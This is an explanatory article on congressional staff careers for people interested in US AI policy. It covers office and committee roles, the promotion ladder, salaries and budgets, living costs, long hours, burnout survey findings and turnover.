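# Low pay, long hours, turnover and burnout in congressional staff careers for AI policy

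## How congressional staff jobs work

Members, committees and party leaders of the US House and Senate employ congressional staffers to research policy, write bills, answer constituents and run their offices. Their workplace is commonly called "the Hill". A person who wants to shape how the United States governs artificial intelligence (AI) could take one of these jobs, or could work at a federal agency, a think tank or an advocacy group instead. Career advisers often recommend Congress because they think its staff have a good deal of influence over policy, sometimes within a few years of leaving university. They also warn that entry-level pay is low, hours are long and many staff leave within a few years.

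Much of this advice comes from 80,000 Hours, which helps people find work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems, including AI. More comes from career guides and personal job accounts posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The Congressional Management Foundation (CMF), a nonpartisan nonprofit, trains congressional offices and surveys their staff about working conditions.

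### Personal, committee and leadership offices

Staff who work on legislation do quite different work depending on whose office they are in, and a draft AI bill can serve as an example. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft in June 2026, which Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also bar states, for three years, from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models.

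A personal office works for one representative or senator. For a bill like this, legislative staff in the sponsors' offices research the problem, meet companies and advocacy groups, settle wording with the other party's staff and look for cosponsors. They also deal with critics. Roll Call reported that a safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In every other personal office, a staffer has to read the text, work out how it would affect the home state or district, and advise the member whether to sign on and how to vote. That staffer nearly always covers other subjects too. House personal offices are on average about a third the size of Senate ones, and a single House staffer may be the point person on foreign affairs, finance, energy and technology.

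Committee staff specialise in the subjects under their committee's jurisdiction and are more involved in writing legislation than personal office staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. If a committee took up the Obernolte–Trahan draft, its staff would find witnesses for a hearing, brief the chair and write questions. They would then draft amendments for the markup, the meeting where committee members revise a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Committee staff do almost none of the constituent work that takes up much of the day in a personal office.

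Nearly every policy job on a committee is on either the majority or the minority staff. The chair, who comes from the majority, directs the majority staff. The ranking member leads the minority and directs its staff, which is usually smaller. The chair controls the agenda, so minority staff often work on proposals that may have to wait until their party wins control of the chamber. Senator Maria Cantwell, the ranking Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for AI legislation in October 2026, a month before her party won the Senate. The framework includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

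Leadership staff work for the Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader and the other party leaders. They manage floor procedure and coordinate the party's members. They matter for AI policy because a bill can clear committee and then stall before a floor vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. That same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Newcomers can mostly ignore leadership jobs, which go to people who have already worked in a personal office or on a committee.

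### The committees that handle AI

Several committees share responsibility for AI. On regulating companies, 80,000 Hours points to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which covers AI research, industry standards and competition with China, and to House Energy and Commerce, which covers commercial regulation and consumer protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee handles AI harms, safety, deepfakes and algorithmic bias. House Science, Space, and Technology oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department's laboratories. A House Judiciary subcommittee has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, but its AI work is mostly about copyright and patents. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees of both chambers handle military and intelligence uses.

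The Appropriations committees also belong on the list, though a job seeker could easily miss them. Congress usually spends money in two steps. One law authorises an agency to do something, and a separate appropriations law supplies the funds. The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed as part of the defence bill for fiscal year 2021, authorised $4.8 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation's AI work but did not provide the money. The appropriators decided how much the foundation could spend each year.

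The House refers a bill that crosses several committees' jurisdictions to all of them, while the Senate almost always picks one. House committee staffers can therefore expect at least a chance to work on an AI bill that falls partly under their committee's jurisdiction, but their Senate counterparts may not get one if the bill goes to another committee.

Congress may soon add a committee on AI. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote in November to both candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking them to consider a select committee on AI alongside the existing committees. Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026). Either committee would presumably need its own staff, whose jobs would be among the few in Congress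 devoted entirely to AI.

### The job ladder

Congressional staff jobs are easiest to understand starting with the most junior. The table follows the Senate Employment Office's *position descriptions*, with interns and some committee titles added. House offices use much the same titles but are often less strict about experience.

| Personal office job | Experience a Senate office prefers | Main work | Nearest committee job |
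|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | None | Phones, mail, tours, notes on hearings | Committee intern |
| Staff assistant | 0–2 years | Front desk, visitors, mail, sometimes driving the senator | Staff assistant |
| Legislative correspondent | 0–2 years or more | Researching and drafting replies to constituents; helping senior legislative staff | Research assistant, where there is one |
| Legislative assistant | 3–5 years or more | A policy portfolio: proposing and drafting bills, briefing the member, recommending votes | Professional staff member or counsel |
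| Legislative director | Substantial Hill or executive branch experience | Setting legislative priorities and managing the legislative staff | Chief counsel, policy director or deputy staff director |
| Chief of staff | Significant management experience, plus Hill or executive branch experience | Budget, personnel and policy for the whole office | Staff director |

Many Senate offices add another rung, the legislative aide, who has a small portfolio and still answers letters.

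The lowest jobs have little to do with policy. A former intern told 80,000 Hours, for its older profile *Congressional staffer*, that they spent much of 2004 and 2005 opening mail so that nobody more important would be exposed if a letter contained anthrax. A staffer newly promoted to a legislative job in the House may still spend half to three quarters of the day on constituent mail. Some of this work is interesting, because replying on a new subject can require the office to decide its position. But legislative assistant is usually the first job with a steady influence on policy.

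Moving up from staff assistant to legislative assistant takes two to three years in the House and three to five in the Senate, according to a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who had worked on policy in Washington for several years and had talked with more than two dozen people about Congress. These are rough figures based on experience, not personnel records, and the writer says that luck matters a great deal. They fit the other sources fairly well. The Senate Employment Office says that offices prefer legislative assistants with at least three to five years of related policy experience. 80,000 Hours says that staff can often move into "legislative work" after one to two years, which is quicker, but that phrase could well include a correspondent's job.

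This is fast by the standards of most professions. *Congressional Staff* (Petersen, 2010) described short career ladders on which people can gain substantial responsibility relatively quickly. It may still feel slow to someone interested in AI. By the Forum writer's figures, a graduate who became a staff assistant in January 2027 would become a legislative assistant in 2029 or 2030 in the House, or between 2030 and 2032 in the Senate.

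People with a graduate degree or several years in industry, a think tank or an agency can skip the junior jobs and apply directly for legislative assistant or committee positions, although many offices would rather promote someone they already know. A congressional fellowship is another way in. An outside programme such as TechCongress or the Horizon fellowship pays the fellow's salary for a limited time, usually about a year, so the office gets extra help for free. Offices like this arrangement. At the time of the Forum guide, TechCongress fellows were receiving more than seven placement offers each on average. Fellows are supposed to work at roughly the level of a legislative assistant, but they spend the early months learning how Congress works, and some offices train them badly.

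### Terms of employment

Congress has 535 voting members, and for most purposes each is a separate employer. The Congressional Research Service (2025), the research agency that serves Congress, notes that members generally set their own employment policies for personal, committee and leadership offices. These offices have no common grade scale like those used in federal agencies. Two legislative assistants may have different salaries and leave, and work very different hours, because they work for different members and chiefs of staff. General statements about "Hill jobs" average over many small workplaces, so an applicant will learn more by talking to people who have worked in the particular office.

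The pay a House member can offer staff depends on the Members' Representational Allowance (MRA), the yearly budget for running the office. In *Congressional Salaries and Allowances* (2025), the Congressional Research Service says the MRA must cover staff, travel, mail, equipment, supplies and rent for district offices. The MRA is a single sum, which the member decides how to divide, so a raise for a legislative assistant leaves less money for flights home or district office rent. Members must personally pay for any overspending, and they may not supplement the budget with committee funds or, with narrow exceptions, campaign funds.

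House offices are limited by headcount as well as money. A member may use the MRA to employ no more than 18 permanent staff, a cap unchanged since 1975, plus up to four others, such as part-time workers or paid interns. About half of personal office staff work in the district, where they mostly handle constituent services. An office at the cap might therefore have nine permanent staff in Washington to cover scheduling, press, the front desk and every legislative subject. When AI work increases, the office will probably assign it to someone who already covers five other subjects.

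The Senate equivalent is the Senators' Official Personnel and Office Expense Account, which is also a single sum for the senator to divide. Part of it rises with the state's population, so a senator from a populous state can afford more staff, and each staffer can cover fewer subjects.

Each office also sets its staff's hours, within a congressional calendar that the staff don't control. The Senate Employment Office warns that a staff assistant who doubles as the senator's driver may have to work "extended and unscheduled hours, including nights, weekends and holidays." Legislative staff also work such hours whenever a hearing or vote is near.

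Roles in Congress are "pretty much always partisan", according to 80,000 Hours, which adds that past associations with a party, even donations, can shut a person out of many jobs on the other side. The exceptions are mostly administrative posts on committees, whose holders serve both parties. Newcomers have to choose a party early, and 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* warns that switching later is rare. The choice halves the number of possible employers. It also ties their job prospects to election results, which can feel arbitrary on an issue like AI, where both parties have members with serious proposals.

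Congressional staff can lose their jobs in an election, however good they are. If a member loses, the office closes and the staff are out of work. A retirement has the same effect but gives them more notice. House members face voters every two years and senators every six, so jobs in a Senate personal office are safer in this respect. Committee staff are partly protected from the defeat of a single member, but they are exposed to a change in party control because the majority can hire more people, especially in the House. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 midterms. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will take over the committee chairs and have posts to fill, and some Republican committee staff who worked on AI bills over the summer will be looking for work.

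## What congressional staff are paid, and why

Congress decides how much its offices can spend each year, and each member decides what to pay their own staff. Most of the recent increases have gone to the lowest-paid House staff. Pay for experienced policy staff has risen less, and on committees it is well below its level of twenty years ago, adjusted for inflation.

### From the appropriation to a salary

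The yearly legislative branch appropriations bill funds pay in House personal offices through a single sum for all members' representational allowances (MRAs). For fiscal 2026, Congress kept that sum at $850 million, the same as the year before, although the House had asked for $910.4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). The House's fiscal 2027 bill would raise it by 6 percent to $900 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Legislative Branch*. Divided equally among 441 offices (435 representatives, five delegates and Puerto Rico's resident commissioner), the new total would be about $2.04 million each, an increase of about $113,000. A member who spent the whole increase on pay could give each of 18 permanent staff a raise of about $6,300.

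Congress had not enacted the bill by mid-November. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reported that a stopgap law was funding the government until December 11 and that appropriators expected to leave some bills to the next Congress. The Senate's draft omits the House's own budget because each chamber customarily accepts the budget the other sets for itself. The $900 million therefore has a good chance of being enacted, but offices can't count on it yet.

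The Committee on House Administration uses a formula to turn the total into an allowance for each member. According to the Congressional Research Service, every member gets $1,434,751 for staff and $134,412 for office expenses, plus amounts for travel, rent and mail that vary by district. The average allowance in 2025 was $1,928,107. Allowances had not changed since 2023, while prices had risen nearly 6 percent.

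If a member spends exactly the staff component on 18 permanent employees, their average pay is about $79,700. If the chief of staff and legislative director earn the 2025 medians for their jobs, $185,000 and $119,400, the other sixteen average about $70,600. The cap of 18 does not itself hold salaries down, but members who want a large staff have to pay less per person. An office with only 14 employees could pay them an average of $102,000, though each would have more to do.

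Some members don't spend their whole allowance. Unspent money goes to the Treasury to reduce the deficit, and members of both parties have boasted of returning it, according to *The Road to Fair Pay* by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns for changes in how Congress works. Issue One argues that this comes at their own staff's expense. The political reward for thrift helps explain why pay is low. Democrats in close races blocked a raise for members in 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Eager to Increase Staff Pay But Fear Voter Backlash*. Raising staff pay may be politically safer. In a 2022 poll by the progressive group Data for Progress, voters supported a minimum salary for congressional staff by a 26-point margin (DeCleene, *A Bipartisan Majority of Americans Support Raising the Minimum Congressional Staff Salary*).

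The Speaker of the House sets a minimum and a maximum salary for House staff by order. The minimum is $45,000. The maximum for 2026 is $228,000, the same as Level II of the Executive Schedule, a federal pay scale for senior appointees. Until 2021, the maximum was slightly below members' salary, which Congress has frozen at $174,000 since 2009. Staff can now earn more than the member they work for, and the median House chief of staff does.

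Senators have more to spend than House members. The average for fiscal 2026 is $4.66 million per senator, and amounts range from $4.30 million to $6.62 million depending on the state, according to Senate Appropriations Committee figures. The maximum staff salary is the same as in the House, but Issue One reported in 2024 that the Senate had no comparable pay floor.

### Salaries by job

The older 80,000 Hours profile of congressional staffers still lists average salaries from 2013, which are now far too low. The median House legislative assistant earned $48,863 in 2011, $49,400 in 2016 and $77,983 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026). Much of that rise was inflation, but pay grew 18 percent in real terms after 2016.

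The table combines those House figures with the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Staff Pay, Selected Positions, FY2001-FY2025* (2026) and its companion reports on senators' offices and House committees. The table shows median pay for 2025 (fiscal 2025 in the Senate) in 2026 dollars, so each figure is 2 to 3 percent higher than what staff received.

| Job | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
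| **Personal offices** | | |
| Staff assistant | $61,643 | $58,173 |
| Legislative correspondent | $62,921 | $68,551 |
| Legislative assistant | $80,110 | $93,124 |
| Legislative director | $122,657 | $176,778 |
| Chief of staff | $190,046 | $227,901 |
| **Committees** | | |
| Staff assistant | $69,910 | $61,282 |
| Professional staff member | $129,509 | $125,499 |
| Counsel | $149,718 | $145,374 |
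| Staff director | $228,032 | $230,148 |

A newcomer will probably earn somewhat less than these medians. The Congressional Research Service counted only people who held the same job in the same office for the whole year, which excludes recent hires and people who left. Its pay figures also include overtime and bonuses. A quarter of the House staff assistants in its sample earned $54,867 or less in 2025, before the adjustment for inflation. The equivalent figure for legislative assistants was $76,000, not far below the median.

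Some of the samples are small. The pay figure for House legislative correspondents is based on 28 people and fell by 9 percent in a year, which may be due more to who was in the sample than to a change in pay. Staff with the same title can also do very different work.

Pay differs widely between offices. A Senate legislative director earns about $54,000 more than one in the House. A professional staff member on a House committee earns about $49,000 more than a legislative assistant in a House personal office, though the committee staffer often has more experience.

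### Covering rent in Washington

Junior staff have difficulty living in Washington on their salaries. Issue One measures this using a "living wage", which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate from what a single adult without children needs for basics such as housing, food, transport and medical care. The estimate leaves out restaurant meals, holidays, owning a car and saving for retirement. For Washington, it was about $42,600 in 2020 and $48,700 in 2023.

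Issue One estimated that 13 percent of congressional staff based in Washington earned less than a living wage in 2020, and 4.6 percent did in 2023. Among staff assistants, the share fell from 70 percent to 28 percent. Issue One used salary records from LegiStorm, which compiles congressional pay data, and left out interns, fellows and staff shared by several members.

The share of staff earning less than a living wage fell much more in the House than in the Senate. In 2021, it was 11 percent in each chamber. In 2023, it was 2.8 percent in the House and 7.6 percent in the Senate, where 40 percent of staff assistants still earned less than a living wage.

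Issue One gives part of the credit to the House pay floor of $45,000, which Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced in May 2022 and which took effect that September. Fortune (2022) reported that she hoped it would open these jobs to people who could not have afforded to take them before. At least half of the House staff assistants in the Congressional Research Service's 2021 sample had earned less than the floor. But Congress had also raised House office budgets by 21 percent in 2022, and money for senators' offices by only 5.5 percent, so comparing the chambers can't separate the effect of the floor from the effect of the extra money. Without larger budgets, the floor might have led some offices to employ fewer people.

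The pay floor is still $45,000. The Speaker's order of January 2025 kept it at that level, and the Congressional Research Service still listed it in September 2026. The floor does not rise with inflation. Consumer prices in the first half of 2026 were about 13 percent above their 2022 average, so it would have to be about $50,900 to buy what it bought when Pelosi introduced it.

The gap between the pay floor and the living wage has widened. The living wage was about $49,700 in 2024 and, if it has since risen with national prices, is now roughly $52,400, or $7,400 more than the floor. The median House staff assistant earns about $9,000 more than the living wage, so the typical junior salary now covers the basics for one person. But in the official House Workforce Survey in 2023, only 58 percent of House staff said their salary covered their living expenses.

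Rent is the largest problem for the lowest-paid staff. In *Working on the Hill*, an old, undated R Street Institute article, former Hill staffer Kevin Kosar put the rent for a studio in a bad part of Washington at $1,500 a month or more. Even $1,500 would take 40 percent of the salary floor before tax, and rents have presumably gone up since. House staff also get only one paycheck a month, which makes a deposit or an unexpected bill harder to manage.

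### Earnings given up later

Experienced staff can usually pay the rent. Their problem is that they could earn much more elsewhere, though the evidence for this is weaker. Michael Beckel of Issue One said in Roll Call's *Can knowledge be power?* that there are "huge financial incentives" to leave for the private sector. Kosar said that lobbying firms and the executive branch both pay better. Both men want Congress to keep its staff longer, and neither compared salaries for people with similar experience.

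The median staff assistant earned $38,730 in 2020, 30 percent below the national average starting salary for graduates, according to Issue One's *Why Congress Needs to Invest in Junior Staff*. That implies an average starting salary of about $55,300, or $70,700 in 2026 dollars. If graduate pay has only kept up with prices, a House staff assistant now earns roughly 13 percent less than the average new graduate, a much smaller gap than in 2020 but one that still matters in an expensive city.

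The Congressional Research Service also compares changes in staff pay with changes in the General Schedule, which sets salaries for most white-collar jobs in federal agencies. Between 2016 and 2025, General Schedule pay in Washington fell by about 2 percent after inflation. Pay rose by 18 percent for House legislative assistants and 4 percent for House legislative directors. Pay for their Senate counterparts fell by between 7 and 8 percent, more than General Schedule pay did. Because these figures measure changes in pay rather than pay levels, they don't show whether an agency would pay a particular person more.

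Committee staff have done worse over a longer period. After inflation, median pay on House committees was 23 percent lower in 2025 than in 2006 for professional staff members and 21 percent lower for counsels. Professional staff on Senate committees lost 19 percent. These are some of the most useful jobs for someone who wants to draft AI legislation. The legal maximum may also limit pay for the most senior staff. In both chambers, the median committee staff director earned within 2 percent of that maximum in 2025.

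The financial sacrifice is presumably largest for people whom AI companies also want to hire. Someone who could earn an illustrative $150,000 on a company's policy team but becomes a House legislative assistant at $80,110 would give up about $210,000 before tax over three years. As a professional staff member on a House committee, the same person would give up about $61,000 over that period. The choice between Hill jobs can therefore matter almost as much financially as the choice to work on the Hill at all, although a committee job is harder to get.

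Salary comparisons leave out benefits. The government contributes to staff health insurance and pensions from a separate account, and the House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Legislative Branch* (2026) includes $421 million for these and other benefits. Both chambers also have programmes that help employees repay student loans, up to annual and lifetime limits. Someone with large student debts should ask a prospective office about loan repayment before comparing its offer with one from a company or think tank.

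### Who can afford the job

Staff whose salaries don't cover their bills often rely on family money. Issue One says that people from affluent families have long had the best chance of getting low-paid entry-level jobs in Congress, because relatives could help them. Other staff have taken second jobs. Anne Meeker, a former congressional staffer and managing director of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernising Congress, told Roll Call that offices find it hard to recruit people from "nontraditional" backgrounds at these salaries, such as those who support children or parents. The living wage doesn't reflect their expenses, because it is calculated for a single adult with no dependants.

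Low pay is probably one of several reasons people of colour are underrepresented among House staff, because wealth is so unequal by race. For every $100 held by white households in 2022, Black households held $15. People of colour made up about 42 percent of the US population that year, but 18 percent of senior House staff in 2022 and 30 percent of House staff overall in 2023. The gap is widest in senior jobs, which pay well, but people usually reach those jobs through junior ones.

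The screening often starts with internships, since 43 percent of House staff began their congressional careers as interns or fellows. Before 2017, only a tenth of congressional interns were paid. Congress began to fund intern pay in 2018, but in 2019 the average was only $4.62 an hour in the House and $10.14 in the Senate, according to the advocacy group Pay Our Interns. The House's fiscal 2027 bill would keep funding at the current $46,800 per member's office, enough for one full-time intern all year at $22.50 an hour or three interns for four months each. But members don't have to pay their interns, so applicants may want to ask whether an internship is paid.

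Issue One wants the Senate to adopt a pay floor and both chambers to link their floors to inflation. It also wants the House to pay staff at least twice a month and members to pay every intern and spend their full office budgets. Linking the House floor to inflation would be cheap. Raising one salary from $45,000 to $50,900 costs an office $5,900 a year, about 0.3 percent of the average allowance, although staff who earn slightly more would probably expect raises too. The link would do almost nothing for legislative assistants or committee staff, whose pay will rise only if budgets grow and members choose to spend the money on salaries.

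Two former staffers are trying to improve pay by making it easier to compare. House salaries are public, but the records are scattered and hard to use. David Tennent, who realised after leaving a House office that he could have asked for more, started Capitol CNCT, an app that shows average salaries by job, party and chamber. Omar Awan's HillClimbers compiles salaries and shows common promotions. Applicants can use these tools to check an offer before accepting it.

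Some Democratic staff tried to unionise instead, seeking better pay and conditions. Their drive began with a burst of activity in 2022, but Republican leaders moved to block it after their party won back the House. Democrats could let it resume when they take control in January 2027. A union would presumably still have to bargain office by office, with House members whose allowances are fixed for the year.

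## Long hours, burnout and turnover: what staff surveys show

Most congressional staff work at least 50 hours a week, and most plan to leave Congress within five years. The evidence for both is fairly good, although it dates from before the pandemic. The evidence on burnout is weaker, because the most recent survey had only 138 respondents, mostly long-serving managers, and measured signs of burnout rather than burnout itself.

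### Where the hours come from

The best figures on hours come from the Congressional Capacity Survey, which covered nearly 800 staff in 2017 and 2019. *Congressional Brain Drain*, by Furnas and LaPira, the political scientists who ran the survey, reports that more than 65 percent worked at least 50 hours a week and 20 percent worked at least 60. Among senior staff, 65 percent worked at least 60 hours, so promotion brings better pay but probably also longer hours.

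Long weeks also lower staffers' hourly pay. A House legislative assistant who earns the median of $80,110 and works 50 hours a week makes the same per hour as someone who earns about $64,100 and works 40 hours a week.

Staff work these hours partly because they cover so many subjects. The average legislative staffer deals with two to six issue areas every day, according to Furnas and LaPira. A staffer who covers AI might spend most of the day preparing the member for a hearing on farm loans, then read a new AI bill in the evening.

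Email and social media have also made it much easier for constituents to contact an office, but staff still have to read and answer the messages. In *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices*, Crosson, Furnas and colleagues (2021) examined payroll records for 120,000 staff in 1,090 House members' offices and found that members had moved resources from legislation to constituent work and other representational activities since the 1990s. Washington offices accounted for more than 70 percent of staff time in the 1970s and about half in recent years. The remaining legislative staff have to cover the same range of policy with less help.

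The calendar also concentrates the work into short periods. When Congress is in session, members usually spend only part of the week in Washington, so hearings, votes and meetings pile up on the same few days. Recesses are usually quieter for legislative staff, but the end of the year is often busy because party leaders tend to settle large bills shortly before a deadline, and members try to attach smaller bills that would never get their own floor vote. The National AI Initiative Act became law as part of a larger bill. A staffer who wants to get an AI provision into such a bill, or keep one out, may have to check new text overnight.

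Committee staff also work long hours, despite their narrower responsibilities. Arya Hariharan, a former chief oversight counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked people considering investigative jobs in the next Congress, "Are you prepared to not sleep very much". She also called the Hill a lovely place to work, according to *Now hiring* (Macagnone, 2026).

### What the surveys show about burnout

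CMF has surveyed congressional staff for years, but its surveys have changed too much in size and purpose to show whether burnout has risen. The largest, run with the Society for Human Resource Management, covered more than 1,400 staff in Washington and in district and state offices, according to Roll Call's *What Working in Congress Means to Staff* (2013), a column by a CMF employee. Four in five respondents said their work gave them a sense of personal accomplishment, and three in four reported passion and excitement about it, according to Roll Call's *How to Engage the Congressional Workforce* (2013). CMF concluded that congressional staff were more engaged than the wider US workforce. These results count against the idea that most staff are miserable, but they don't rule out burnout, since people who care about a job may be more willing to overwork.

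CMF's next surveys were smaller and asked senior staff mainly about how well Congress worked. Its 2017 report used answers from nearly 200 of them and attributed Congress's lack of expertise to budget cuts, according to The Washington Times (2017). Partnership for Public Service's *State of the Congress 2022* (2022) reports that in February 2022 CMF surveyed 128 staff whom it had recruited as "knowledgeable institutionalists". Two-thirds had worked in Congress for more than ten years. CMF had chosen them for their knowledge and reputation, which made them good people to ask about Congress as an institution but not representative of staff in general.

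The 2024 report has the figures that bear most directly on burnout. Goldschmidt (2024), in *State of the Congress 2024*, presented a survey that CMF conducted between August and November 2023. It included a new question about how often respondents had various experiences at work:

- 81 percent felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs.
- 84 percent felt frustrated that they could not help or achieve as much as they would like.
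- 51 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans, or about 48 percent of the two groups together, were considering leaving Congress because of heated rhetoric from the other party.
- 59 percent of Republicans and 16 percent of Democrats were considering leaving because of heated rhetoric from their own party.

The Republican figure in the last item may partly reflect the timing. House Republicans were fighting among themselves in autumn 2023, and in October a few of them helped remove their own Speaker, Kevin McCarthy.

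About 70 percent of respondents in each party also said they personally received insulting or threatening messages at least somewhat frequently, and 63 percent of all respondents felt anxious about their own and their colleagues' safety. These pressures have little to do with hours or pay, and a larger office budget would not remove them.

Goldschmidt says that feeling overwhelmed and frustrated "may lead to burnout". The "may" is reasonable, because burnout usually means lasting exhaustion, detachment and a loss of effectiveness, and a chief of staff can feel overwhelmed during a budget fight and recover in the August recess. Frustration at achieving too little may be the more worrying sign for people who want to work on AI policy, because they would take the job mainly to achieve something, and AI bills can stall even after clearing a committee.

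### How far to trust the 2024 figures

CMF invited about 2,723 people to take the 2023 survey, and 138 did, a response rate of 5 percent. With so few answers, the result depends heavily on who chose to reply. The most overwhelmed staff may have been too busy to reply, in which case the true figure could be higher than 81 percent. But the survey was about civility and dysfunction in Congress, so people angry about those subjects had more reason to fill it in, which would make the figure too high. There is no good way to tell which effect was larger.

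The sample also left out people who had already quit. About 55 percent of respondents had worked in Congress for more than ten years, and they could presumably tolerate the job better than colleagues who left after two. The survey would therefore tend to understate how hard the work is on a typical newcomer.

CMF's method of calculating percentages, however, makes them higher. It excluded neutral and "don't know" answers, which left between 97 and 138 people for each question. If only 97 gave an opinion about feeling overwhelmed, 81 percent of them would be 79 people, or 57 percent of everyone who took the survey, a much smaller majority.

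The larger problem for someone starting out is that CMF didn't survey people at that stage. It invited chiefs of staff, legislative directors, district directors, communications heads, committee staff directors and a few others, but not legislative correspondents or legislative assistants as a group. Only 16 percent of respondents had five years or less in Congress, and only about 14 people were legislative directors. Goldschmidt found that 36 percent of younger respondents felt overwhelmed "very frequently", a higher share than among older respondents. However, almost all the younger respondents were born between 1981 and 1996, so they were mostly managers in their thirties rather than recent graduates.

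Junior staff may well be better off than their bosses in some ways, because they work shorter weeks and have less responsibility, but they also have less control over their work and earn less. The survey can't show whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages. These appear to be CMF's latest figures from a survey of this kind.

### How long staff stay

The most familiar statistic about turnover is that congressional staff have an average tenure of 3.1 years. Furnas and LaPira give this figure in their summary without defining tenure. New America, which published their report, treats it in *Overworked and Underpaid* as the length of a whole stay on the Hill. But if the figure comes from Furnas and LaPira's survey, it must be time served so far, because all respondents still worked in Congress.

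The average time staff have served so far can be shorter or longer than the average full stay. Suppose every staffer stayed exactly six years. On a typical day, some would have just arrived and others would be about to leave, so the average time served would be three years, half the length of a full stay. Now suppose nine in ten new staff stayed two years and one in ten stayed twenty. The average full stay would be 3.8 years, but the average time served would be 5.7 years, because the veterans would make up a large share of the people at work on any given day. Congress has both staff who leave early and staff who spend their careers there. The 3.1-year figure is decent evidence that Congress has an inexperienced workforce, but we can't tell from it how long a newcomer will stay.

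About 65 percent of surveyed staff planned to leave Congress within five years, and 43 percent planned to leave by the end of the current two-year Congress. These figures don't measure actual departures, because some of these people will have stayed when a better job opened up elsewhere in Congress, and others who meant to stay will have lost their jobs.

Official pay records avoid the problems of surveys but measure something narrower. Petersen and Eckman (2016) used them in *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2006-2016* to calculate how long House staff had been in their current posts. The median barely changed over the decade for 13 of 16 job titles and rose by six months or more for the other three. Citing this work, the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress concluded that most positions in members' offices turned over about every two years.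 A promotion from legislative correspondent to legislative assistant starts a new post, so a person could change posts every two years and still spend a decade in Congress. Petersen and Eckman also counted people partway through their time in a post, so their figures may understate how long people stay in each one.

Lower-paid staff typically left their positions sooner, a pattern Petersen and Eckman thought was similar to entry-level jobs elsewhere. About 60 percent of congressional staff are under 35, so some of the turnover would happen in any workplace with so many young people. LegBranch's *How Long Do House and Senate Staff Stay In Their Jobs?* reports that the time Senate staff spent in a position mostly increased over the same decade.

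Turnover in the House has been worse since then. Hetrick (2023) reported in *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst* that turnover was 55 percent higher in 2021 than in 2020, and attributed the jump to the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Retention improved by 8 percent in 2022, when the House raised office budgets and introduced its pay floor, but turnover was still the second worst since at least 2001. The extra money may have helped, but one year's improvement after such a bad year is weak evidence that it did.

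LegiStorm's *Congress and state legislatures 2025 in review* (2026) gives the latest figures, an average turnover index in 2025 of 0.72 for House offices and 0.29 for Senate offices. The index gives more weight to higher-paid jobs, such as chief of staff, as Axios' *House staffer turnover hit decades high in 2021* (2022) explained, so 0.72 doesn't mean that 72 percent of House staff left. It is more useful for comparisons, and by this measure House turnover was about two and a half times Senate turnover.

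Differences between individual offices can be even larger. Representative Victoria Spartz, an Indiana Republican, had a turnover index five times the House average in 2025. Republican House offices had nearly 75 percent more turnover than Democratic ones, but LegiStorm attributed much of this to moves into the executive branch after Donald Trump's election. High turnover can therefore reflect a bad boss or good job opportunities elsewhere, and an applicant would have to ask former staff which it was.

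### Leaving by choice

Many staff treat the Hill as an early stage in a career elsewhere. "Most people already have their mind set on leaving," LaPira said in Roll Call's *Will COVID-19 close the revolving door?* (2020). Among those who wanted to move to the private sector, about half hoped to become lobbyists. In 2025, 755 former congressional employees registered as lobbyists, over 45 percent more than in 2024, according to LegiStorm. Part of that rise was probably cyclical. LegiStorm's *Revolving door in Congress* notes that such moves usually slow in presidential election years and pick up afterwards.

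But better pay can't be the whole explanation. In the Congressional Capacity Survey, 55 percent of staff wanted to continue working in the public sector, yet more than half of that group planned to leave Congress. Some presumably wanted to work for an agency, where they could carry out policy or specialise in one subject. One House chief of staff told CMF that it was increasingly hard to keep experienced people because of "workloads, burnout, dysfunction" and low pay. This seems right to me, since staff who could put up with any one of these drawbacks may not put up with all of them at once.

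### Losing the job, and the jobs that open up

Other staff leave because the member of Congress they work for leaves. The November 2026 midterms have made this unusually common. In January, 110 House members and 19 senators, a quarter of the House and nearly a fifth of the Senate, will not return to their current seats, according to PBS News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026). Each House office can have up to 18 permanent staff, so as many as 1,980 House jobs will end, about half of them in Washington if these offices are typical. Some departing members are moving to another elected office and may take staff with them.

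Nearly all these jobs will reappear under new employers, because each new member gets a budget to staff an office. But new members choose their own staff, and where a seat has changed parties, they are unlikely to hire the old staff. A Republican legislative assistant who spent two years learning AI policy may be out of work in the same month that the Democrat who won the seat is looking for someone to cover technology.

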